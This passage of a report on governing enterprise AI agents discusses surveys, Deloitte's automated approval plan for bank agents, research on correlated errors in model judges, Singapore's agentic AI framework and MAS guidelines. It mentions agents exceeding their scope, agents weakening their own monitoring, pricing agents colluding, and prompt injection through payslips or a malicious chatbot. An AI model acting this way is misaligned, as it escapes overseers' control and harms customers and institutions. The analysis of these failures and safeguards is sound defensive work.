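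So a company whose agent once opened an unexpected web page counts the same as one whose agent gave away a password. The question covered no fixed period and didn't ask whether anyone suffered a loss. Its wording also assumed that something went wrong. The published answers don't include "don't know", even though only 52% of respondents said their company could track and audit all the data an agent accesses. The others may have missed incidents or guessed at them.

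SailPoint doesn't say how many people answered this question, either. Only 82% said their company used agents. If SailPoint asked only those respondents, the figure for the whole sample is about 66%. If everyone answered, the 18% who had no agents or didn't know could account for nearly all the "never" answers, in which case almost every company with agents reported a problem.

Later descriptions of the finding used stronger language. SailPoint's chart refers to actions beyond the intended scope, its conclusion calls them "unauthorized actions", and McKinsey calls them "risky behaviors". The host of McKinsey's podcast then introduces the number as "our research". The survey supports a more modest claim, that by spring 2025 many security staff at large companies believed an agent had overstepped its limits.

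Later surveys give very different rates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, and more than half reported agents exceeding their scope. Zenity, a security vendor, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed roughly 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and only about 8% reported an AI-related incident. Its respondents were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. The gap between 80% and 8% is too large to attribute to better controls within a year. More likely, few companies would classify an unexpected web search as an incident.

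### Inventories, owners and off switches

Large companies are using more agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among organisations with revenues of at least a billion dollars, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures are lower than SailPoint's 82% partly because SailPoint counted any use of an application that contains agents.

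Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) has the closest evidence on whether companies know which agents they have, and IBM's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026) has a larger sample. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* gives the answers on ownership from Ivanti's (2026) survey of IT staff. The best source on stopping a system is the poll in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) from ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security staff.

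| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | More than 300 security chiefs and executives | Identity software | Fewer than half can confidently say where their agents are, what they can access and what they may do |
| IBM | 2,000 technology chiefs, early 2026 | AI software and consulting | 70% say teams deploy technology faster than IT can track |
| Ivanti | 1,500 IT professionals at employers of 500 or more, February and March 2026 | IT and security software | 85% say every agent and workflow in IT has a named, accountable owner; 42% say accountability holds up in practice |
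| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related fields | Training and credentials | 12% have a documented, regularly tested process to shut down or override AI systems; 56% don't know how long a halt would take |

None of these surveys checked an actual inventory. Okta measured confidence, and IBM asked about technology in general. Larridin, an AI-measurement company, asked more than 350 senior leaders about inventories. According to SalesTechStar's *New Study Shows C-Suite Leaders Highly Confident in AI ROI*, 38% had a complete inventory of AI applications, though not of agents specifically. Keeping a list of agents will get harder, since the companies in IBM's survey expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027.

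Ivanti's result is the most revealing because Ivanti asked about ownership both on paper and in practice in the same survey, and the answers differ by 43 points. However, the survey covers only agents inside IT departments, and the loan agent belongs to the lending department. Answers also vary with seniority. In a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, reported by Fortune (2026), 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 57% of managers and professionals below them.

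A named owner must also be able to tell what the agent did. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals, covered in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% said their organisation runs agents on shared or generic service accounts, a practice KPMG warns against.

ISACA's 12% is the most worrying figure in the table, but it needs careful interpretation. The question covers all AI systems, including chatbots that a company may never need to stop quickly. Another 39% of respondents didn't know whether a documented process existed, so the true share could be higher. An auditor may not know how to halt a system that an engineer at the same company can halt. In a preview of the poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% believed they could halt a system within 60 minutes. Even an hour is slow for the loan agent, which would decide about 83 more applications in that time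 if they arrived evenly around the clock.

### Why maturity scores can't show that controls work

A maturity score grades how developed a company's governance is, usually based on the company's own answers. McKinsey's trust survey uses four levels. The average score for responsible AI rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, and only about 30% of organisations reached level three or higher for agent controls. Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged up to 2.6, and those without averaged 1.8. This gap doesn't prove that ownership helps, because governance is one of the things the score measures, so having an owner probably raises it directly.

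The share of organisations reporting incidents stayed at about 8% while the scores rose. The survey can't show whether the controls did little or prevented a rise as companies used more AI. Its finding that confidence in incident response fell is also weak, because it rests on only about 40 organisations (8% of 500). Almost 60% of them, or about 24, gave views that McKinsey calls "satisfactory or negative", which includes respondents who were satisfied.

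One comparison does link controls to incidents. *IBM Study*, a summary on the website Rallies of a survey by IBM, reports an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in a year, and 25% fewer at organisations that build control into their systems. Even if the respondents counted correctly, those organisations may also have more money, better engineers or less dangerous uses for their agents, any of which could explain the gap.

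Better controls can even make a company look worse in a survey. Suppose one bank's agent makes 100 wrong payments and the bank, which has no monitoring, notices 10. Another bank monitors its agent closely and notices 36 of the 40 wrong payments it makes. The second bank would report more than three times as many incidents, although its agent made fewer than half as many mistakes.

The bank with the loan agent could get much better evidence from its own records. When it introduces the check against salary payments, it could apply the check to a random half of applications for the first month, then compare missed repayments in the two halves a year later. The agent would be the same and the applicants would differ only by chance, so a large difference in missed repayments would be good evidence that the check had prevented bad loans.

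## Deloitte's plan for approving bank agents automatically

A bank has to assess the risks of each agent before it goes live. *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks*, from Deloitte's UK arm, is about banks that want thousands or tens of thousands of agents. If each risk assessment takes three working days, assessing 10,000 agents would keep 136 people busy for a year, and many of the agents would change and need reassessment within that year. Deloitte proposes having other AI agents make most of the risk decisions. The plan has strengths, but Deloitte publishes no error rates for it, and recent experiments suggest that using one model to check another is less effective than it seems.

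### How the framework works

Deloitte calls the process the Agentic Development Framework. Its seven stages are information gathering, risk assessment, design, build, testing, deployment, and ongoing control and oversight. The design stage covers the whole business process around the agent, including manual checks. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* puts this stage before the build because some banks build the agent first and add controls later, usually when the pressure to expand is greatest.

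All seven stages rely on a structured record of each use case, which Deloitte calls the Specification. It covers the business purpose, technology, data, risks and controls, along with every decision and the reasons for it. Both people and software can read it, and the bank keeps it up to date for as long as the agent exists. As a practical test of its quality, Deloitte says a human reviewer should be able to reach a decision from the Specification alone, without asking the agent's owner, because an AI agent can't do so if a person can't.

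Several kinds of agent work on this record. Guidance agents help owners and engineers fill it in, and another agent checks the proposal against the law and the bank's policies. Risk agents in the second line then rate the inherent risk, with a separate agent for each type of risk. Control design agents propose measures to reduce it, and risk agents judge whether the residual risk is within the bank's appetite. The risk agents decide most cases, but those above a set threshold go to a person in the risk function. An agent built on a platform the bank has already assessed inherits the platform's ratings and controls. This saves a lot of work but also copies any mistake in the platform's assessment to every agent built on it.

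The deployment gate is part of the software pipeline that puts finished programs into live use. It blocks an agent's release unless the Specification contains the required approvals and controls. If the agent passes, the pipeline sets up the approved logging, access limits and monitoring, and adds the agent to the bank's inventory. The gate protects the bank only if every agent has to pass through it, and an agent that a team switches on inside a supplier's product may bypass it. Because some agents have weakened their own monitoring, neither the agents nor their builders should be able to change the gate's rules.

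Deloitte would introduce guidance agents first, then risk agents, then the gate. A bank might do better to build the gate before the risk agents, since the gate works just as well with human approvals and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

People keep six jobs: identifying use cases, judging very high-risk ones, taking responsibility for the risk agents' decisions, carrying out manual controls, taking responsibility for each agent in operation, and providing independent assurance. Deloitte says these will always remain manual, but it marks identifying use cases and independent assurance as manual only "for now". If agents took over assurance, one agent could propose a control, another could approve it, and a third could confirm the approval was sound, with no person involved.

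### The loan agent's path to approval

The head of consumer lending describes the loan agent. The guidance agent flags that the record has a limit per loan but no daily limit on the total, so she adds one. The risk agents rate credit, fraud and data protection risks separately. They rate fraud risk high because applicants supply the documents and the loan agent releases the money.

Deloitte leaves it to the bank to set the threshold for whether a person now reviews the case. Suppose the case falls just below it. The control design agent proposes the check against salary payments, and this check should cut the expected loss from 20,000 to 4,000 euros a day. The bank tolerates a loss of 5,000 euros a day, so the loan agent gets provisional approval.

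At this point the 4,000 euros is only an estimate, because nobody has built the check. In testing, the check stops six of ten bad loans instead of the estimated eight, which leaves an expected loss of 8,000 euros a day. Once the team enters that result in the Specification, the status changes to "no-go" and the pipeline blocks the release. The team has to add another control and test again. If the lending department later wants to raise the loan limit to 7,500 euros, that also triggers a new assessment.

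Owners can see the provisional status while they edit the record, so they can keep rewording their answers until the rating improves. Repeated attempts are risky even when the owner doesn't intend to deceive, because the rating can vary from run to run. If a risk agent has a 4% chance of missing a high-risk case on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 34% chance of missing the case at least once in ten attempts. The bank should keep every version of the record and let only a person lower a rating.

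### The case for automation

The best argument for the plan is that a bank with ten reviewers and 10,000 agents won't assess each one carefully by hand. It will delay most of them, or its reviewers will approve forms they have barely read. If risk agents handle the routine cases, the reviewers can spend their time on the loan agent.

Automated assessments are also more consistent because risk agents all apply the same written method, while two human reviewers may rate the same agent differently if one is stricter or more tired. The bank can test that method on hundreds of invented cases before relying on it, which would be impractical with a team of people.

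The plan may help most with reassessment. If a supplier updates the model behind 3,000 of the bank's agents, human reviewers would need 9,000 working days to reassess them all, so in practice they would reassess very few. Risk agents could reassess all 3,000 whenever the record changed. The pipeline also records approvals, test results and settings as the work happens, so an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct them from emails a year later.

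Uniformity has a cost, however, because a risk agent with a blind spot will approve every agent that falls into it.

### Can one model check another?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, calls it essential that risk management and testing stay separate from development teams. Its non-binding consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), accepts that AI may do some of the monitoring as long as people remain accountable. Deloitte's risk agents can meet both conditions in theory, because the risk function would own the agents and named people would answer for what the agents decide.

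But independence also requires that the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as whatever it checks. Suppose the control design agent proposes a weak control, such as telling the loan agent to ignore hidden instructions in payslips. If the risk agent runs on the same model, it may miss the weakness too.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models won't necessarily prevent shared mistakes.

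Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a risk agent's work. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

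Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the failure that matters most here, in which two models both accept a false claim and so nobody raises an alarm. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, a pair jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims. The rate depends on how often each model errs (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation between their errors (ρ):

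joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered joint misses only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A bank therefore can't assume that buying its risk agent from a different supplier gives it much protection.

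Adding more models helps little when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority view of 100 people set the correct answer for each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. Human annotators shared errors too, but much less, and Kohli's comparable figure for them was 5.8 independent votes.

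Sometimes every model fails on the same case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those 17. That was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

These tasks all had short answers, and none involved rating an AI agent, so a bank can't apply the percentages directly. Still, the results show that agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

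### Models that favour their own work

Deloitte's plan also has agents judge text that other agents wrote. Guidance agents help write the Specification that risk agents read, and risk agents assess the controls that control design agents propose. If a risk agent uses the same model as the agent whose work it judges, the model is in effect assessing its own output.

To measure whether models favour their own work, researchers have to rule out that the work is simply better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted outside judgement of the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of other models as the outside judges. Every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even though it wasn't told who had written each one. Revealing who wrote the answers reduced the bias by only about 8%,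 so hiding authorship doesn't solve the problem.

The effect isn't universal. *UDA* (2025) reports that it ranged from +90% to −38% on one benchmark, so some models underrated their own answers. Using another model from the same provider may not avoid the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites Pombal and colleagues, who found that models favoured others of the same family even with a detailed scoring guide. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

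The bank can test for this. For 100 past cases, it could have both a control design agent and a human specialist propose controls. The risk agent and a group of experts would then score all 200 proposals without being told who wrote them. If the risk agent scored the design agent's proposals well above the experts' scores, but did not do the same for the specialist's proposals, the bank should use a different model for one of the two agents.

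### What a 4% miss rate means for 10,000 agents

Suppose a bank has 10,000 agents, of which 500 are high-risk, and its risk agent misses 4% of those and wrongly escalates 5% of the other 9,500. The bank would release 20 high-risk agents that no person had reviewed. Human reviewers would see 955 cases, including 475 escalated wrongly. At three days per case, that is work for 13 people, compared with 136 if people reviewed every agent.

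The table compares three ways to reduce the 20. It assumes that human reviewers always recognise a high-risk agent, which is optimistic. The lower threshold cuts misses to 1% but raises false alarms to 20%. The second model has the same error rates as the first, and the correlation between their errors is 0.26. An alarm from either model sends the case to a person.

| Arrangement | High-risk agents released without human review | Human reviews | Full-time reviewers |
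|---|---|---|---|
| Risk agent alone | 20 | 955 | 13 |
| Plus human re-review of a random 10% of approvals | 18 | 1,860 | 25 |
| Lower escalation threshold | 5 | 2,395 | 33 |
| Plus a second, different model | about 6 | about 1,300 | 18 |

Random re-review is a poor way to catch mistakes, because reviewers have to read about 450 files for each high-risk agent they find. But without it, the bank could not know that the miss rate is 4%. The estimate is still rough. If the sample contains two missed agents, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 72.

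The second model looks like the best value, but this depends heavily on the correlation between the two models' errors. If the errors were independent, both models would miss fewer than one of the 500 cases. At the correlation of 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues found within families, both would miss about eight, and at 0.65 about 13. When each model rarely errs, correlation accounts for nearly all the joint misses, so using a different model family could matter more to this bank than it did in their experiment. The bank would have to measure the correlation on its own cases. Replacing the first model with an equally accurate one would still leave 20 misses, though in different cases.

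Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy check that the bank could run without knowing the correct answers. It could ask each risk agent, in separate questions, whether it is true that "this agent can release money without human approval" and that "this agent cannot release money without human approval". A risk agent that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a risk agent is right, because an agent can give consistent answers that are wrong.

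Fixed rules would be a better safeguard for the most dangerous agents. The bank could have a person review every agent that can pay out money, decide on credit or search all customer records, whatever its rating. Software can read those permissions from the bank's systems, so a persuasive description or a model's blind spot couldn't exempt an agent from review. The FSB points out that an agent with an unimportant task may still have access to sensitive data, which is a good reason to base the rule on the agent's access rather than its task. This rule would send the loan agent to a human reviewer.

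The bank would also need evidence for the 4% figure. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 4%, it would have to test the risk agent on at least 74 high-risk cases without a miss. Few banks have assessed that many high-risk agents, so most would need to invent some of the cases. They could also run the risk agent alongside human reviewers for several months, with people still making every decision.

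### Whether any bank does this

Deloitte cites no pilot of its plan, and no named bank appears to have reported using AI agents to make second-line approvals. Many banks also lack the records the plan depends on. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026), which surveyed 135 senior leaders at large banks, found that 72% of banks had fewer than half of their AI use cases in a central register, and only 44% monitored the risks of agentic AI across the whole lifecycle.

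The FSB describes the practices closest to Deloitte's plan, at some large international banks it doesn't name. Their inventory software tracks approvals automatically and has checkpoints at key stages, but software that tracks an approval doesn't decide whether to grant it. Some of the more advanced banks also certify an agent for use within defined boundaries, so that several teams can reuse it. Some banks with fewer AI systems still keep their inventories in spreadsheets.

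Commonwealth Bank of Australia governs AI more conventionally. According to iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance*, the bank classes AI as a material risk, so its board sets a risk appetite for AI every year, and a dedicated committee oversees the technology.

StackAI, a software vendor, says its agents cut an unnamed bank's compliance reviews from two or three days to 30 minutes. Those reviews covered new payment products, not AI agents. StackAI's account is about speed and capacity, so it offers little evidence of how many risks the agents missed.

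## Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI

Singapore's framework starts from the premise that people must stay accountable for what AI agents do, whereas Deloitte would let agents approve most of a bank's new agents. Some of the framework's most practical advice is about keeping human approval from becoming a formality.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first in the world to give companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents. KPMG had published its ten controls six months earlier, so the framework was new mainly because a government wrote it. IMDA based it on a general AI framework from 2020 and published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026,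 after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts, called dimensions.

### Assess and bound the risks first

According to IMDA, the impact of a failure depends on how much error is tolerable in the field, what sensitive data the agent can see, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions can be undone. The likelihood of a failure depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and the agent's exposure to untrusted data. Most of these factors indicate high risk for the loan agent.

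One of the framework's case studies shows a way to combine the factors, though the framework itself has no formula for doing so. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. The company first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles the lowest-risk 60% of tickets, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

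Dayos scored types of action instead of giving the whole agent one rating, and the bank could do the same. Reading a payslip would fall in the lowest tier, while paying out a loan would need approval because it is hard to undo. The third question is then a problem because a person may not be able to review every payout, and the case study doesn't explain what to do when an action is both dangerous and impractical to review. The bank's best option is probably to restrict payouts with a lower loan limit or a cap on the daily total.

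IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every step of the system, to find the routes an attacker could use. At the bank, the trace starts with an uploaded payslip. If the payslip's full text reaches the model that can call the payment tool, instructions hidden in the text can reach the model too. The bank could have a separate program pass on only the monthly income, in a field that accepts only numbers. This would block the hidden instructions, but a forged payslip could still supply a false income.

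IMDA also wants companies to tie each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The agent's permissions should expire, and it shouldn't be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, a clerk who can approve loans of up to 2,000 euros shouldn't be able to get a 5,000-euro loan approved by asking the agent.

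### Make people accountable

The second dimension divides responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders set the permitted uses and the overall approach to risk; product teams build, test and monitor the agent; security teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses; and users follow the rules and report faults. This division is less strict than the three lines model because it has no separate role for internal audit, which a bank would have to add.

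IMDA suggests human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes decisions
- irreversible actions
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval

The framework's examples of irreversible actions include making payments. Taken literally, this would cover every loan the agent pays out. But IMDA also accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, and elsewhere it gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. The bank's 5,000-euro limit fits that example, though the framework gives no method for choosing the amount.

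Requests for approval should be short and state the risk clearly. In a complicated case, the reviewer might edit the agent's plan instead of accepting or rejecting it, and in a high-risk case the reviewer might have to record a reason. If no reviewer is available, the system should block the action. For the loan agent, that should mean holding the application, because refusing it would penalize the applicant for the bank's staffing problem.

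### Control the agent and prepare its users

Under the third dimension, companies apply technical controls from design to live operation. IMDA wants companies to test whole workflows as well as final answers, and to run each test several times. The tests should check whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order with the right inputs, and asks for approval when it should. Companies then release the agent gradually by limiting who uses it, which tools it has or which systems it can reach.

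Version 1.5 adds advice for companies on managing changes: define what triggers a review, such as a new model or a drop in performance, and sort changes by risk. IMDA gives prompt refinements as an example of minor changes that may get a lighter review. A lighter review could be a mistake for the loan agent, because rewording the instruction for reading salaries could affect 2,000 applications a day. The bank should rerun its test cases after such a change and classify it by how many decisions it alters.

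The fourth dimension covers users. People outside the organization who deal with an agent, such as loan applicants, should know that they are dealing with one, what it may decide, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. The bank would still have to give that contact the power to reopen a refusal, because having someone to contact doesn't entitle an applicant to a new decision.

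Employees who work with agents need training in how agents fail, and enough practice to keep their own skills. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, which would leave the company unable to do that work when an agent stops. The loan agent's fallback already has too few clerks, and after two years without assessing an application, those clerks might also be slow.

### What the revision added on multiple agents and suppliers

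The first of the new multi-agent risks is agent sprawl, in which agents multiply without central management. IMDA then describes three ways agents fail together. They may interpret the same request differently, or they may pursue conflicting goals, as when a support agent offers refunds that a revenue agent blocks. They may also collude without any instruction to do so. For example, pricing agents at rival companies could watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones. Researchers have studied such collusion with simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it with language models.

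IMDA says researchers are still working out how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. It advises testing agents separately and together, including what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one of them. It also recommends limiting shared memory and having agents exchange structured messages instead of free text. These measures suit a bank that splits its loan agent into three, but they do little about collusion between companies, because no bank can test its competitors' agents. The framework has no specific control for that risk.

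The revision also adds the use of a supplier's agent as a risk factor, because the company may see and control less of what the agent does. The framework advises companies to cover security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to ask the supplier for narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of every tool call. If the supplier can't provide these, the framework advises finding another supplier or keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

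The drug company MSD goes further by confining agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own products by default, because the supplier tests its agent there and may never have tested it elsewhere. At a bank, such a rule would stop an agent in the customer-records software from reaching another supplier's payment system, even if both suppliers offered a connection.

### Three case studies

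Organisations supplied the framework's case studies about their own agents at IMDA's invitation. A company whose agent had failed badly would have had little reason to volunteer, so the cases are weak evidence that the designs work. They are most useful as descriptions of those designs.

Tencent's CodeBuddy is a coding agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys software. It can read files without approval, but needs approval to change files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or make network requests. Approval to change files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. Tencent lets users loosen these settings for low-risk projects to reduce alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many approval requests.

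The permanent approvals are the weak point, because a harmful command may resemble one that the user has already allowed. To address this, Tencent monitors for suspicious commands and asks the user to approve them again. In its example, a developer has allowed a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file. This protects the user only if the monitor notices the difference. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language, which helps people who can't read them. But the explanation appears to come from the agent, and an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions might describe its command misleadingly.

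GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, limited where its coding agents could work. It gave its developers two assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use them, and only on systems that weren't critical and held less data. The agents couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, tried out a list of approved connections and had specialists attack the safeguards. The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to contractors.

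GovTech also learned that the approvals demanded too much of people's attention. It now lets users choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without approval. The sandbox limits the damage even when no one is watching, so people can focus on actions that reach outside it. The case study doesn't report the number of incidents or blocked attacks, so it is unclear how much either phase reduced the risk.

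PwC Singapore's case describes how the firm divides responsibility for three agents that draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports, using templates and source material. The owner of the use case is accountable for whether the task suits an agent and for arranging human oversight. The technology risk team advises on controls. PwC's AI Factory builds the system, monitors it and manages changes to the model, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. PwC says the agents produce a draft in seconds, but it doesn't report how long the checking takes or how many errors the specialists find, so it's unclear whether the agents save time overall.

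Most of the other results in the framework concern time and money. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, and another company cut a questionnaire task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The main exception is a test in which Google and Singapore government agencies jointly examined agents that operate a computer through its screen. When an agent filled in applications for social assistance, it included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. In another test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and in some instances it did. The account gives no percentages, but it is more informative than the success stories because a bank can test its own agent for both failures.

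### Can human approval be meaningful?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable so far. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how long reviews take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others', but it sets no thresholds. None of its case studies reports an approval rate, an override rate or a count of missed errors, so GovTech's experience is the nearest thing in the framework to evidence that frequent approval requests tire reviewers.

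The first obstacle to having people review the loan agent's decisions is time. If a person spends six minutes on each of the 2,000 daily applications, the reviews take 200 hours a day, which requires 29 reviewers working seven hours each. Doing the whole job by hand would take 80 clerks, so full review uses up more than a third of the labour that the agent saves. If the bank assigns only five reviewers, it can still claim that a human approves every decision, but each decision gets about 63 seconds.

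Reviewing 5% of the applications takes ten hours, which two people can manage. How much protection this gives depends on how the bank chooses the 5%. The table's assumptions are that the agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, or 20 a day, and that the targeted selection catches half of the errors.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Hours | Reviewers | Wrong decisions that a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
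| Every decision, six minutes each | 2,000 | 200 | 29 | 20 |
| Every decision, about one minute each | 2,000 | 35 | 5 | 20, briefly |
| Random 5% | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Targeted 5% | 100 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

As with Deloitte's risk agents, a random sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, and here it misses 19 of the 20 errors. The bank could target cases in which the recorded income doesn't match the salary payments, or in which the same applicant has applied twice in a week. It should select these cases by fixed rules rather than by the agent's confidence, since an agent that has misread a salary may still report high confidence. Assuming that the rules catch half of the errors is optimistic for a new agent. If 20 of the 100 daily reviews were chosen at random, the bank could learn over time which errors the rules miss.

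Reviewers can miss errors in the decisions they check. If 1% of an agent's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who handles 70 applications a day sees less than one error a day on average, and someone who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time. This makes the override rate hard to interpret. Over 21 working days, a perfect reviewer would override about 15 decisions, and one who misses half the errors would override about seven. But a perfect reviewer would also override about seven if the agent made half as many errors. IMDA says a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, but the rate alone can't confirm it.

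Response times are more revealing, because nobody can properly check a file in 20 seconds if it takes six minutes to review. But reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the file open while they do something else. Comparing reviewers will find a careless individual, but not a whole team that has become careless.

The better test is to plant known errors in the queue, as suggested for KPMG's oversight control. If the bank hid 50 errors among a month's 42,000 applications and reviewers caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 67% to 89%. At 80%, 29 people reviewing every application would still miss four of the 20 daily errors. The bank could then judge whether those people would do more good elsewhere, for example by checking income against salary payments before the agent decides.

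So approval can be meaningful for a few dozen well-chosen cases a day, but probably not for 2,000. For the rest, the bank has to depend on limits that work without human attention. This choice is also a legal matter in some places, since the EU AI Act requires human oversight for certain uses.

### What "voluntary" means

Companies don't have to follow the framework, but Conventus Law states that they remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, including those of agents they obtain from someone else. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that Singapore has no legislation specifically about the use of AI. An agent's mistake is therefore mostly covered by the same law as a mistake by an employee or an ordinary program.

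If a Singapore bank's AI loan agent discloses one applicant's salary to another, the bank's duties to protect personal data apply whether or not it adopted the framework, and adopting it gives no immunity. The framework might still matter in a dispute, because the affected applicant's lawyer could cite it as a description of what careful companies do and ask why the bank did less. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give that argument. A bank that departs from the framework's advice would be wise to record its reasons at the time.

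The government may want firmer rules. In October 2026 the ministry said that existing guidelines apply to the risks of agents and that it was reviewing the safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). Teo said the government was studying stronger protection for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

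### The financial regulator's guidelines

Banks in Singapore also have to satisfy the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. MAS consulted on AI risk guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final text on 7 October 2026, but the guidelines have not yet taken effect. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The first deadline covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI lifecycle and the institution's capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

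Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage them across the AI lifecycle, manage risks from third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight, including setting a risk appetite.

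| | IMDA's framework | MAS's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that deploys agents | All financial institutions |
| Technology | Agents, mainly those built on generative AI | All AI, including agents |
| Force | Voluntary guidance | Supervisory expectations |
| Status in December 2026 | Version 1.5 in use | Issued; takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 |

MAS wrote the guidelines and also supervises the bank, so the bank can't treat them like a consultant's advice. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution is accountable for AI in the services it delivers, even when another company developed, operates or provides it. If the bank buys its loan agent, it may be able to recover some of its losses from the supplier under the contract, but it still answers to MAS if the agent wrongly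 refuses a loan.

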